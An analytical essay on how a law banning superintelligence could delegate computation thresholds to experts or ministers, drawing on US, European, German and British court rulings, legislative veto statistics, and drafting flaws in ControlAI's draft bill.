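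Epoch AI's range for g gives a rough idea of σ. If its 80% range of 2 to 50 represents a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a legislature that sets its limit two years ahead using the best guess of 10 will typically miss by 1.1 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 12. On this model, the legislature should prefer experts who want a limit ten times too high to making its own guess. But that assumes the experts learn the true rate. If they typically miss by a factor of 4, the legislature should tolerate a bias of only up to a factor of about 8. The model also treats a limit ten times too loose as no worse than one ten times too strict, which hardly anyone who wants a ban on superintelligence believes.

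Different reasons for delegating also call for different kinds of body. Legislators who want expertise should choose people who share their aims and keep a veto over them. A veto defeats the purpose if legislators want to commit themselves to a policy, because they would use it when they were tempted to abandon that policy. ControlAI's draft gives the minister control over the numbers, so it could provide speed and some expertise but little commitment.

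A legislature can oversee an expert panel by auditing it regularly or by waiting for people to complain. Waiting takes less effort, but it would probably work badly here. A company whose training run has just become illegal will complain at once, but when the limit is too loose, the people at risk are the general public, who may never learn that a dangerous run was legal. A legislature that relied on complaints would therefore hear mostly about limits that were too strict, even if no one tried to capture the panel.

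Delegation also helps politicians avoid blame. They can take credit for banning superintelligence and leave the panel to defend unpopular results, such as a ban on a hospital's research model. If a dangerous system falls below the limit, the minister and the experts can blame each other, since the experts chose the limit and the minister signed it.

### Where measurement turns into judgement

The democratic objection is that deciding what people may build is a value judgement, and expertise in machine learning gives nobody a special right to make it for everyone else. The usual reply is that elected legislators make that judgement when they pass the prohibition, and the experts only measure. This is true of some of the work. For example, a panel can determine whether a new technique cuts training computation by a third without taking a view on what society should permit.

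The division breaks down when the panel has to turn an uncertain measurement into one number. Suppose that training becomes dangerous at 10²⁴ FLOP today, and a panel has to set next year's limit. On Epoch AI's range, the danger level will probably have fallen to between 5 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²² by then, with 10²³ in the middle. If the panel thinks each order of magnitude too loose is as bad as each order of magnitude too strict, it should choose 10²³. If it thinks looseness is 99 times worse, it should accept only a 1% chance that the limit is above the danger level, which means choosing about 5 × 10²¹. The second limit is almost 20 times lower than the first only because the panel weighs the two errors differently, and no experiment could determine the right weighting.

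Scher and colleagues made this kind of judgement when they recommended conservative limits because setting them too high would do so much harm. Their reasoning is sensible if one shares their fears. But someone who thought superintelligence was decades away, and had a relative waiting for a drug that AI might help discover, could accept all their measurements and still want higher limits.

Choosing what to test raises the same difficulty. A panel that lists hacking but leaves out mass persuasion has decided which danger matters more. A vaguer prohibition leaves more of these decisions to the panel, and a ban that didn't define "superintelligence" would leave it nearly all of them. Legislators could keep more of the decisions by stating how much risk they will accept and asking the experts to work out the limit. But to do that, the experts would need a credible estimate of the probability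 that a given training run leads to disaster, which nobody has.

We can't derive from theory the size of b for any real panel, or how often ministers and parliaments would use their vetoes. The model above also favors delegation, because it compares a legislature that sets a number and never updates it with a panel that keeps its number current. A panel may also leave its number unchanged. The EU can revise its computation threshold for AI by delegated act, but has not yet done so.

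## What courts have held about crimes defined by delegated lists

Courts in the United States and Europe let officials maintain lists that determine what people can be imprisoned for, as long as the legislature itself has decided what kind of conduct is criminal. The cases concern designer drugs, beef labels, minced pork and supermarket vitamins. No court has ruled on a delegated ban on superintelligence, because no such ban is in force, but a company charged under one would raise many of the same objections. The judgments are better evidence on legal certainty and legitimacy than on adaptability or capture, because judges ask whether a minister had the power to change a list and seldom consider whether the change came in time.

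### The principle of legality

The principle of legality allows the state to punish people only for what a clear law already made a crime when they did it. It requires the law to be accessible, meaning that people can find it, so unpublished thresholds raise separate difficulties. The law must also be foreseeable, meaning that people can work out beforehand whether an act would be a crime. The ban on retroactive punishment stops the state from creating an offence or increasing the penalty after the act. Countries differ most on who may define a crime.

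Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires criminal laws to be clear and forbids applying them retroactively. The German constitution goes further and reserves the basic decision about what is criminal to parliament. American judges reach similar results under the US Constitution. It forbids retroactive criminal laws, its guarantee of due process makes very vague ones void, and its separation of powers limits what Congress can delegate.

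Publishing numbers in an annex helps people foresee what is criminal. But letting officials choose and amend those numbers raises questions about who defined the crime and which version of the annex applies to a given act.

### Designer drugs and the intelligible principle

In the early 1980s, American drug makers evaded the official drug schedules by altering a molecule slightly, so that the new drug had much the same effect but was not on the list. AI developers might one day evade a computation limit in a similar way. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Touby v. United States* (1991), adding a drug to the schedules typically took 6 to 12 months. The Attorney General had to ask the health secretary for a scientific evaluation and could not list the drug if the secretary recommended against it. In 1984 Congress created a faster route. After 30 days' notice, the Attorney General could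 list a drug for a year, extendable by six months, without the health secretary's consent.

The Attorney General had delegated this power to the Drug Enforcement Administration, which used it to list a stimulant called Euphoria temporarily. While the listing was in force, DEA agents found a working laboratory in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby. After their convictions, the Toubys argued that Congress had given a prosecutor its power to create crimes.

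All nine justices rejected the argument. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't give away its power to legislate, but it can leave decisions to officials if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" for them to follow. The requirement that a listing be necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety" was such a principle. The Toubys argued that a delegation should have to meet a stricter test when it is used to define crimes. The justices found their precedents unclear on this and did not decide it, because the drug statute would have passed a stricter test anyway. Under the statute, the Attorney General had to consider the history and extent of the drug's abuse and the risk to public health. Listing a drug in the most serious schedule also required findings that it had a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use and no accepted safety under medical supervision.

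The statute barred direct court challenges to a temporary listing, but the justices held that defendants could still contest the listing at trial. Thurgood Marshall, joined by Harry Blackmun, wrote separately that this opportunity was "a constitutional necessity" when criminal law enforces administrative standards.

*Touby* is the nearest American precedent for an emergency change to a superintelligence annex. Drafters could copy its method by allowing a lower computation limit only if the expert body finds that training below the old limit can now produce a listed ability. A company on trial could then argue that the evidence did not support the finding. The ruling gives less support to anyone who wants experts to hold real power. The justices saw no constitutional problem in Congress removing the health secretary's veto over temporary listings, or in one official both writing the list and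 prosecuting people under it.

### How far Congress can delegate now

The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for excessive delegation only twice, both times in 1935, according to the *Harvard Law Review* comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). In 2019 the Court upheld Herman Gundy's conviction for failing to register as a sex offender. He had committed his offence before Congress created a national registration scheme, and the statute let the Attorney General specify how the scheme applied to earlier offenders. Four justices voted to uphold the conviction because they read the statute as requiring earlier offenders to be registered as soon as feasible, which left the Attorney General to decide little more than the timing. Samuel Alito supplied the deciding fifth vote but offered to reconsider the delegation doctrine in another case. Since the three dissenters also wanted a stricter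 test, a change seemed likely.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court kept the intelligible principle test, contrary to expectations. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect contributions from telephone companies to subsidise service for groups such as poor households, rural areas and schools. It set no rate or cap, requiring only that the money be "sufficient". A private non-profit company projected the costs and revenues, and the FCC used these projections to set the contribution percentage each quarter (25.2% at the start of 2022). Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, objected that Congress had given away the power to tax and that the FCC had then passed it to a private company.

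The group wanted a numerical limit in the statute. The majority answered that a law allowing the FCC to collect up to $5 trillion would include such a limit without constraining the agency, while tight criteria in words might constrain it well. By the same reasoning, a Congress that authorised any computation limit between 10²⁰ and 10³⁰ FLOP would give little guidance to the department choosing the limit.

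The judgment also supports updating. The statute described universal service as an "evolving level" of service that the FCC would redefine as technology advanced. The majority accepted this because the criteria stayed fixed even as the services changed. The FCC could fund only services that were essential, widely used and affordable. An annex to a superintelligence ban would work the same way if the statute defined the danger and the annex was updated as the technology changed. However, the majority repeated that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's decision will "affect the entire national economy" than when it settles a narrow technical point, such as what counts as a country grain elevator. A limit that stopped most advanced AI development would need a good deal of guidance from Congress.

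The Supreme Court struck down a 1930s law that let private coal producers set rules for their competitors, but later allowed producers to make recommendations that an agency could reject. It also upheld the FCC's use of a private contractor. The FCC reviewed the contractor's figures, and the resulting percentage took effect unless the FCC changed it within 14 days. A panel with members from industry could probably propose thresholds on similar terms. A private panel whose vote bound everyone would much more closely resemble the arrangement the Court struck down.

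*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) matters for the wording of a ban. Herring fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for government observers on their boats, and the Supreme Court used the case to end *Chevron* deference, under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the words mean. But Congress may still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, and judges check that the agency stayed within that power and reasoned properly. If Congress banned "superintelligence" without saying who defines it, judges would follow a department's definition only if its arguments persuaded them. If Congress told the department to define it by rule, using stated criteria, judges would leave much more of the choice to the department.

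Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, suggests that the justices lost interest in the nondelegation doctrine because *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine already address their concerns. Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect clear authorization from Congress before accepting that an agency has power over a matter of vast economic or political significance. The power to halt the training of most advanced models surely qualifies, so Congress would need to grant it explicitly.

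### Vague risks and knowledge of the list

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a clause counting any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another" as a violent felony was too vague to enforce. Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to possessing a gun after an earlier felony. Prosecutors sought a minimum of 15 years because he had three previous convictions for violent felonies, and they relied on the clause to count one of them, for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, estimate its risk and decide how much risk was enough, and after several attempts they still could not do this consistently. The majority added that it had no general objection to words such as "substantial risk" when a jury applies them to what a defendant actually did.

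That distinction could be a problem for a ban on superintelligence. Jurors can apply "substantial risk" to a driver on a wet road because they know roughly how cars behave on wet roads. For a training run, they would have to imagine a superintelligent system, which nobody has built, and estimate the chance that the run could lead to it. They would not have to make that estimate if the crime were exceeding a published computation limit.

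A delegated list does not settle what the developer has to know to be guilty. Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", powders that imitated illegal stimulants and that federal law treated like listed drugs if they were similar enough. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could prove the required knowledge by showing either that he knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know which substance it was, or that he knew the features that made it similar to a listed drug, even if he had never heard of the law. Someone who knows he is selling heroin, a listed drug, can be convicted even if he doesn't know it is listed, because ignorance of the list is no excuse.

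A developer who knows how much computation a run uses is like someone who knows that the powder is heroin. If American judges applied this reasoning to a ban with a "knowingly" requirement, a company could not defend itself by saying that it had missed last month's amendment. But heroin has been on the schedules for decades, and nobody is surprised that it is illegal. The difference between 9 × 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP would not alert a conscientious engineer who had not looked up the limit that a run might be illegal.

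### Professionals and legal advice in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights accepts a fair amount of vagueness in criminal statutes. *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993) concerned a Jehovah's Witness whom Greek courts had convicted of proselytism for trying to convert a Christian neighbour. The court found that the conviction violated his religious freedom but not Article 7. The statute was loosely worded, but published Greek decisions had settled what it covered, so Kokkinakis could have known the risk.

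*Cantoni v. France* (1996) concerned Michel Cantoni, a supermarket manager who had sold products such as vitamin C and antiseptics that French law reserved for pharmacists. The statute defined medicines in general terms, and French courts disagreed about whether some of these products qualified. The European Court of Human Rights still found no breach. It reasoned that general definitions always have grey areas, and that people who run a business can be expected to take special care over its risks. With legal advice, Cantoni should have seen that he might face prosecution. AI laboratories have better access to legal advice than a supermarket manager does, so they would find it hard to argue that a broadly worded prohibition took them by surprise.

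The European Court of Human Rights considered crimes that refer to another legal text in a 2020 advisory opinion. Armenia had charged a former president, Robert Kocharyan, with overthrowing the constitutional order, a crime that its criminal code defined by referring to articles of the constitution. The judges did not object to this technique, but Public Radio of Armenia reported that the two texts, read together, must let people foresee what would make them criminally liable, with legal advice if necessary. The judges considered it most effective for the reference to be explicit and for the referring law to "set out the constituent elements of the offence", according to Courthouse News. A statute would follow this advice if it forbade training above the limit in a numbered schedule and stated in its own text who commits the crime and with what intent.

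### Beef labels and pig cartilage

Germany has the most developed law on blank criminal laws, which set a penalty but leave another legal instrument to define the forbidden conduct. A Berlin court fined the owner of a kebab factory €25,000 for keeping 166 kg of beef in cold storage in 2010 with missing or incomplete labels. The statute allowed up to a year in prison for breaking European rules on beef labelling, but only those rules that a federal ministry had named in a regulation.

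Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) struck down the criminal provision of the Beef Labelling Act in *Verfassungswidrigkeit der Blankettstrafvorschrift des Rindfleischetikettierungsgesetzes* (2016). The court held that a ministry may specify the details of a crime but may not decide which conduct is criminal. The Act left that choice entirely to the ministry, so people had to read the ministry's regulation to learn what was punishable. The government argued that anyone in the meat trade knew which European rules were meant. The BVerfG did not need to rule on this argument because the Act itself contained no crime for specialists to interpret.

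The German federal government (Bundesregierung) took two years to send parliament a bill to repair the law, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Rindfleischetikettierungsgesetzes und milchrechtlicher Bestimmungen* (2018), which would also abolish the ministry's regulation on beef-labelling crimes. Leaving some labelling offences unpunished in the meantime was presumably tolerable, but two years without an enforceable penalty would do far more damage to a ban on superintelligence.

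The BVerfG reached the opposite result in *Verfassungsmäßigkeit einer Strafnorm des Lebensmittel-, Bedarfsgegenstände- und Futtermittelgesetzbuchs* (2020). A company had stripped meat from pig larynxes by machine and sold it with bits of cartilage in it, which European hygiene rules forbid in meat products. The penalty was higher, at up to three years, and a ministry had again named the rules that it was a crime to break. But the ministry could choose only rules that matched the powers the statute already gave it to regulate substances and processes in food production in order to protect human health. Parliament had therefore decided what harm to prevent and what kind of act to punish.

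The court's reasoning could almost serve as an argument for a technical annex. The judges wrote that food production is highly technical, and that regulating it requires specialist knowledge and prompt attention to new science. They also held that professionals in the trade must find out their duties, taking expert advice if they need it. But the court described the law as only "still" compatible with the constitution, so it is not a safe model for other laws. Germany's highest criminal court, the BGH, has also upheld a crime whose details were set by a regulation, in a case about oral tobacco with unapproved ingredients.

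Both constitutional rulings state that heavier penalties require more precise statutes. Yet the provision with the lighter penalty failed and the one with the heavier penalty survived, so precision about who decides evidently mattered more than the length of the sentence. Neither ruling establishes how precise a statute must be when the sentence is life imprisonment.

### The British bill under these tests

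British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can quash a minister's regulations. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, they read Acts in line with the European Convention on Human Rights where they can. Otherwise, the higher courts may declare an Act incompatible, but it stays in force. The Strasbourg cases therefore matter directly for Sobel's bill, while the American and German ones are useful comparisons.

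The bill's definition of superintelligence, which depends on the threat to the state, would probably survive a legal challenge. Under *Cantoni*, a law may have grey areas, and professionals are expected to take legal advice. But that advice would help a laboratory less than it could have helped the supermarket manager in *Cantoni*, who could have shown a lawyer his products and earlier French judgments. A laboratory's lawyers would have no judgments to read, and its engineers may not know what a half-trained model will be able to do. Being the first defendant is not in itself a defence. In *Soros v. France* (2011), the Strasbourg court narrowly accepted George Soros's conviction for insider dealing, although French courts had not dealt with a case quite like his.

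Section 8(2) is less well drafted. It presumes that a material improvement in a listed skill shows a substantial risk of superintelligence, but unlike the next subsection, on skipped precautions, it does not allow for "evidence to the contrary". A prosecutor could argue from this difference that the presumption cannot be rebutted. If a court agreed, a company whose model had become better at hacking could not rely on proof that the model was nowhere near superintelligence.

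The European Court of Human Rights allows presumptions against the accused within reasonable limits, as it held in a 1988 case about a man who collected a trunk of cannabis at a Paris airport. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a cocaine case in which the maximum sentence was also life, the House of Lords considered a clause that seemed to make the accused prove that he did not know about the drugs. Most of the judges thought he should only have to offer some evidence of this, which the prosecution would then have to disprove. A British court would very likely interpret section 8(2) in a similar way. ControlAI could avoid the argument by repeating the phrase from the next subsection in section 8(2).

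Life imprisonment is hardest to defend where the Home Secretary can extend the offence. Under section 14, anyone who intentionally pursues a listed accelerant, such as automated AI research, faces the same maximum sentence as someone who sets out to build a superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have more guidance in adding accelerants than the German beef statute gave, and Parliament would vote on additions. But the minister would still decide which branches of science can carry a life sentence, a larger choice than whether to ban cartilage. A list of required findings, like the one in *Touby*, would make the power easier to defend.

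The draft also contains a cross-reference error of the kind defence lawyers look for. Section 20 sets the fine for "an offence under section 13(7)", but the offence is in section 13(9). Section 13(7) contains the minister's duty to review the precautionary assessment.

### A limit that falls in the middle of a training run

ControlAI's draft has no computation limit, so this example uses a different, hypothetical British Act that forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP and lets a minister change the figure. A developer begins a run that will use 9 × 10²³ FLOP over 90 days, or 10²² FLOP a day. On day 45, when the run has used 4.5 × 10²³, the minister signs a regulation that cuts the limit to 5 × 10²³.

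If the new limit applies at once, the developer can continue for

(5 × 10²³ − 4.5 × 10²³) ÷ 10²² = 5 days

and commits a crime by going on after that. The ban on retroactive punishment gives little help, because the crime consists of what the developer does after the change. Had the minister acted on day 60, the run would already have used 6 × 10²³. A court could not punish the developer for having got there lawfully, but it could punish the next day's training. If the Act also made it a crime to possess a model above the limit, the developer would become a criminal overnight by doing nothing.

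A notice period softens this, by an amount that depends on its length:

| Notice from day 45 | Computation used when the new limit applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 × 10²³ | Five more days of training |
| 21 days (the usual British minimum under the negative procedure) | 6.6 × 10²³ | Must stop at once, 73% complete |
| 30 days (as for temporary drug listings) | 7.5 × 10²³ | Must stop at once, 83% complete |
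| 45 days | 9 × 10²³ | Run finishes on the last day |

Notice also gives developers time to finish runs before a new limit applies. With 30 days' warning, this developer could finish by using 50% more chips, since 4.5 × 10²³ ÷ 30 is 1.5 × 10²² a day. A rival with three times the original computing power could complete an entire run of the same size in that time. If the expert body lowered the limit because runs of that size had become dangerous, the notice period would give developers an incentive to complete several of them. ControlAI's draft has a similar gap at the outset, because it would come into force three months after royal assent, which is long enough for a whole 90-day run.

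A more selective transitional rule might let a run finish only if the developer had registered its planned size before the expert body published the proposal. Without registration, any laboratory could claim that it had already started a large run. Counting only the computation used after the change would let the developer reach 4.5 × 10²³ + 5 × 10²³ = 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so the new limit would not affect the run at all. A safer rule would have the developer stop, store the unfinished model under seal and apply for permission to continue. The developer would lose time and money but would not become a criminal for having planned around the old limit, and the model would not be finished until somebody had looked at the risk.

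The effect of a knowledge requirement depends on what the prosecutor must prove the developer knew. If knowing the size of the run is enough, as *McFadden* suggests, the company's own logs will be enough to convict it. If the prosecutor must also prove that the developer knew the new limit, companies have a reason not to read the regulations. ControlAI's draft takes a middle course for individuals, who have a defence if they can show that they did not intend to take part in anything that might be an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior engineer whose managers hid the amendment might succeed with this defence, but a chief executive almost certainly would not. Companies cannot use it.

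The limit might also rise again before the trial, for instance because the technique that prompted the cut turned out not to work on large models. Kocharyan's case raised a related problem, since the alleged acts dated from 2008 and the charge relied on a 2009 provision. Vogiatzis discusses the comparison of old and new criminal laws in *The Second Advisory Opinion by the Strasbourg Court under Protocol 16* (2021). According to the American Society of International Law's summary of the opinion, the court must compare the effects of both laws and apply the more lenient. A developer who had continued training to 9 × 10²³ FLOP despite the lower limit would ask the court to apply the restored one. The prosecution would reply that only a technical figure had changed, not the crime. The Act could settle the matter by stating that the limit in force on the day of the training applies, although a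 European court might not accept that if it regarded the figure as part of the crime.

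## How often legislatures block delegated rules

Courts mostly check whether officials had the power to set a threshold. Objecting to the threshold itself is left to elected legislators, who can usually reject a delegated rule but almost never do. Hodder Education's *The dangers of delegated legislation* cites a count by Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice. One or other House of Parliament rejected 17 of the 170,000 British regulations made between 1950 and 2016, or one in 10,000.

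So few vetoes might mean that nobody is checking, or that officials consult legislators beforehand and drop any rules the legislators would reject. Both explanations are consistent with the same veto rate. Suppose legislators would object to 20% of rules if they studied them, but they study only one rule in 100. They then block 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.2% of rules. They also block 0.2% if they study every rule but officials are so careful that only 0.2% are objectionable. An expert body on superintelligence would be almost unsupervised in the first case and closely supervised in the second.

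### Objections in the European Union

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the legal basis for delegated acts, requires legislators to decide the essential elements of a law themselves. In 2010 the European Parliament said legislators could delegate whatever they did not consider essential, according to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. Two years later, in a case about patrols at sea borders, the EU's Court of Justice took a stricter view, holding that judges can review what counts as essential and that political choices belong in the main law. An EU ban on superintelligence would therefore have to define the forbidden conduct in its own text. The Commission could probably still adjust a computation limit if the text made clear what the limit was for.

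Article 97 of the EU's AI Act shows how the procedure for such a change would work. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the change and notifies Parliament and the Council, which then have three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months. Either can revoke the Commission's power at any time, although changes already in force remain valid. The power lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. The same procedure applies to the computation threshold in Article 51.

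An objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament, including absentees, or a qualified majority in the Council. In April 2024 Parliament blocked a new definition of "engineered nanomaterials" in EU food law by 388 votes to 188, with 47 abstentions, as Parltrack's *Definition of ‘engineered nanomaterials’* (2024) records. Parliament then had 705 seats, so the objection needed 353 votes. If 36 of its supporters had missed the vote, it would have failed despite a lead of more than 150. The case is a useful precedent for superintelligence because the Commission was updating the definition of a contested technology, and elected members refused to treat the update as a technical matter.

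The European Parliament and the Council of the EU rarely block delegated rules. *A dearth of legislative vetoes* (Kaeding and Stack, 2016) counts their vetoes from 2006 to 2016. Parliament blocked five delegated acts and eight measures under an older procedure, less than 0.8% of those it received. The Council blocked two delegated acts and twelve measures under the older procedure, or 0.2%.

Neither the European Parliament nor the Council objected to any of the delegated acts that the Commission adopted to deal with Covid-19, according to Gallinella (2025), in *Executive Accountability in Times of Crisis*. Ten of these acts used an urgency procedure, under which a change takes effect at once and legislators can object afterwards. Some were in force two weeks after negotiations began. The AI Act has no urgency procedure, so even in an emergency the Commission would have to wait for the objection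 period to end, unless both institutions said before then that they would not object.

Veto counts also leave out changes that the Commission never makes. The European Commission (2026) told Parliament that in 2025 it had reviewed the delegated acts and implementing acts (uniform rules for applying EU law) due the following year and given 30% of them lower priority. Agence Europe's *European Parliament’s Environment Committee asks Jessika Roswall to clarify future delegated* reports that the committee asked how the Commission was choosing. Legislators can't veto a rule that nobody has proposed, so they can't use an objection power to tighten a computation limit that has become too loose.

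EU law also restricts how much an expert agency can decide. In 1958 the Court of Justice ruled for Meroni, an Italian steel company that had challenged a levy on scrap metal. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had given private bodies wide discretion to run the levy scheme. The court held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks but not policy choices. In 2014 the court was somewhat more permissive and let the EU's financial markets agency ban short selling in emergencies, because the legislation set detailed conditions. An EU agency for superintelligence could therefore measure how efficient training had become, and perhaps change a limit under conditions set by law, but it could not decide how much risk Europeans should accept.

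### British regulations and the superintelligence bill

Under the British negative procedure, either House can annul a minister's regulations within 40 days, not counting longer breaks. An MP who objects can table a motion, but the government controls the Commons timetable and need not find time to debate it. Fox and Fowler (2021), in *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*, counted over 800 instruments under this procedure in the 2019–21 session. MPs tabled motions against 13 of them and debated eight, five after the 40 days had expired. Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, challenged 11 and got no debate on four.

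Fox and Fowler found six Commons rejections under this procedure since 1946. The last was in October 1979, when MPs annulled an order that abolished the maximum price of paraffin. An official list in Hansard's *HL Deb 06 March 2002 vol 632 cc23-5WA* (2002) differs from theirs and includes a caution that it may be incomplete. It also includes rejections that the government itself sought. In November 1969 ministers asked MPs to vote down four draft orders on constituency boundaries, and in 1975 they moved to annul two of their own regulations.

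Annulment is also a limited check, because it does not undo anything people have already done under the regulations, and the minister can make new ones. If a minister relaxed a safety precaution in July, a laboratory could finish training a model before MPs returned in the autumn and annulled the change.

The affirmative procedure requires a vote of approval, but most of the debate takes place in committees of 16 to 18 MPs. The Hansard Society's *Statutory Instruments Dashboard* counted 154 instruments debated in committee during one session and six in the Commons chamber. MPs generally cannot amend the text, so an MP who supports most of a package but thinks one threshold is too high has to accept or reject all of it. According to the official list, the Commons refused approval to a dock labour scheme in July 1978 and, by 2002, had done so only once more, to a proposed railway in 1996.

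The unelected House of Lords is more willing than the Commons to debate regulations, according to *Living on a prayer (motion)* (Vangimalla and West, 2022). But peers have reason to use their veto carefully. After they delayed cuts to tax credits in October 2015, the prime minister commissioned a review of their powers (Fox, 2016, *Reflections on the Strathclyde Review*). The resulting *Strathclyde Review* (Strathclyde, 2015) proposed letting the Commons overrule the Lords by voting a second time. The government shelved the plan a year later.

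Two House of Lords committees complained in 2021 about skeleton bills, which leave most of a policy to later regulations. The Lords Constitution Committee had already criticised laws that require approval only the first time a minister uses a power, in *The Legislative Process*. It warned that later changes might be just as large but receive negligible scrutiny.

ControlAI's draft of Sobel's superintelligence bill puts the main offences and the longest prison sentences in the Act itself, so it isn't a skeleton bill. But the draft leaves precautions and test thresholds to regulations made under the negative procedure. If MPs treated these regulations as they treated other negative instruments in 2019–21, they would debate about one in a hundred. MPs would presumably take more interest in superintelligence thresholds than in most regulations, but the government would still decide whether there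 was time for a debate.

The draft also applies its stricter procedure oddly. Both Houses would have to approve removing a single computing supplier from the official register, but not changing the test scores used as evidence for a life sentence. New precursor skills need approval, and ControlAI clearly meant the same for new accelerants. However, section 6(5) applies the affirmative procedure to "regulations under subsection (5)", which is the clause itself, instead of subsection (4). Read literally, it would let a minister, without a vote, make another branch of research punishable by life imprisonment. A court would probably correct this obvious slip, but ControlAI could fix the number now.

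### Congress needs the president

For about fifty years, the US Congress wrote vetoes over executive decisions into its statutes, and some let a single chamber act alone. This ended with *INS v. Chadha* (1983), which arose after the House of Representatives voted to reverse an immigration judge's decision to suspend Jagdish Chadha's deportation. The Supreme Court held that a vote with legal effects of this kind must pass both houses and go to the president, like any other law. Congress therefore could not let the Senate alone cancel a threshold for superintelligence. It can still require an agency to give notice and wait before a change takes effect, as it did for computer export limits.

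The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a faster way to cancel rules while complying with *Chadha*. *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes the procedure. An agency sends each new rule to Congress. If the Senate votes within 60 legislative days, a minority cannot filibuster a resolution of disapproval, so a simple majority in each house is enough to pass it. The president must then sign it, or two-thirds of each house must override a veto. If a session ends before the 60 days are up, the next Congress gets a new period, so a new administration and its allies can cancel rules from the last months of the old one.

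| When | Signed by | Resolutions enacted | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | George W. Bush | 1 | A Clinton rule on workplace injuries |
| First Trump term | Donald Trump | 16 | Obama-era rules |
| 2021 | Joe Biden | 3 | Rules from Trump's first term |
| 2025 | Donald Trump | 22 | Biden-era rules |

Congress has blocked 42 rules under the Congressional Review Act, according to Ballotpedia (2025). Agencies issue at least 3,000 rules a year, so that is roughly one in 2,000. The main obstacle is getting the president's signature. Wolfensberger, writing for The Hill, cites a count of 368 resolutions over the eight years to 2024. Congress passed 31 of them, and presidents vetoed 12 of those. Brugger's *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Congress had not passed any against the rules of Trump's second term. Democrats are about to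 take control of Congress, as GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Implications of the Midterms for the Congressional Review Act* (2026) notes, but Trump can veto their resolutions. If his administration set a weak threshold for superintelligence in 2027, the Act would give them little practical power to block it.

Congress has also begun to overturn older decisions. Nine of the 22 disapprovals in 2025 concerned decisions that agencies had never submitted to Congress because they did not regard them as rules, including a land-use plan from 2022. Congress treated three permits for California's vehicle emission standards as rules, although the Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had said they were not. If an agency did not submit a technical threshold, Congress could overturn it years after companies had planned around it.

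A disapproval may also outlast the Congress that passed it. According to Harvard EELP's *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*, the agency may not issue a rule in "substantially the same form" unless Congress authorises one. Suppose a department lowers a training limit from 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Congress blocks the change. The limit would return to 10²⁵, and the department would not know whether it could later try 4 × 10²⁴. *Appeals court to reconsider key Congressional Review Act prohibition* (Guillén, 2026) reports that a full appeals court is now reconsidering how broadly this prohibition applies. A broad reading would be much worse than a British annulment for an annex that needs yearly revision, because a single disapproval might fix a limit permanently.

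Some Republicans want to go further with the REINS Act, which would make major rules lapse unless Congress approves them. The House has passed versions of it several times since 2011, but the Senate has not. The Act would give elected members a real say over a new threshold, but it would also let either chamber keep an outdated one in force by doing nothing.

### Weak oversight or anticipated objections

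Kaeding and Stack think legislators may influence delegated rules even though they rarely veto them. A veto is hard to organise, and the Commission dislikes public fights with Parliament, so both sides have reason to settle their differences earlier. This is plausible, but such talks often happen in private, and Kaeding and Stack present the effect of these talks as a question for further research. Gallinella reads the lack of objections to the Covid acts as a sign of either trust or "bureaucratic collusion". She also notes that the acts were technical and uncontroversial, so legislators may have agreed with them.

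The United States offers a better test of whether officials anticipate vetoes, because the period when rules are at risk has a known start. The next Congress could strike down any rule issued after 16 August 2024. The Regulatory Review describes how the White House office that reviews regulations hurried its most important rules out before then and judged which later ones were likely to survive. Congress struck down two of the more than 100 major rules issued after that date without a court order. Most of the other late rules it blocked had bypassed the office or been issued under a court deadline. Richard Revesz, one of the analysts, ran the office at the time, so he is partly assessing his own work. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if officials were anticipating vetoes.

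They mainly changed the timing, though. The White House protected its vehicle and power plant rules by finishing them early, and nothing in this account suggests that it softened them to suit Republicans. An expert body could do the same by publishing controversial thresholds in the spring before an election, in which case legislators would have influenced its timing more than its judgement about risk.

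The argument that ministers change rules in advance to avoid having them blocked is weaker in Britain. Ministers there have little reason to fear a vote, because they can keep it off the timetable and their own majority would normally win it. Their own MPs may still privately persuade them to change a draft, and such changes would not appear in any count, but Parliament's formal 40-day power to block a rule adds little to that pressure.

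### Expiry dates and compulsory reviews

A sunset clause makes a law or rule lapse on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, so they have to vote to keep it even when nobody has organised an objection. For example, the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 came back to the Commons every six months, and MPs renewed them each time. Sunset clauses are riskier for prohibitions. The US ban on certain assault weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, ended in 2004 because Congress did not extend it. If a superintelligence ban had a similar clause, opponents could end the ban by preventing a renewal vote.

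ControlAI's draft puts expiry dates only on orders to particular companies, and the minister can renew emergency orders without a vote. The draft relies on the six-monthly review of the precautionary assessment for its general rules, but missing the review deadline would not cancel the precautions or the test thresholds. Campaigners could ask a court to order the review, but judges would be unlikely to tell the minister what threshold to set.

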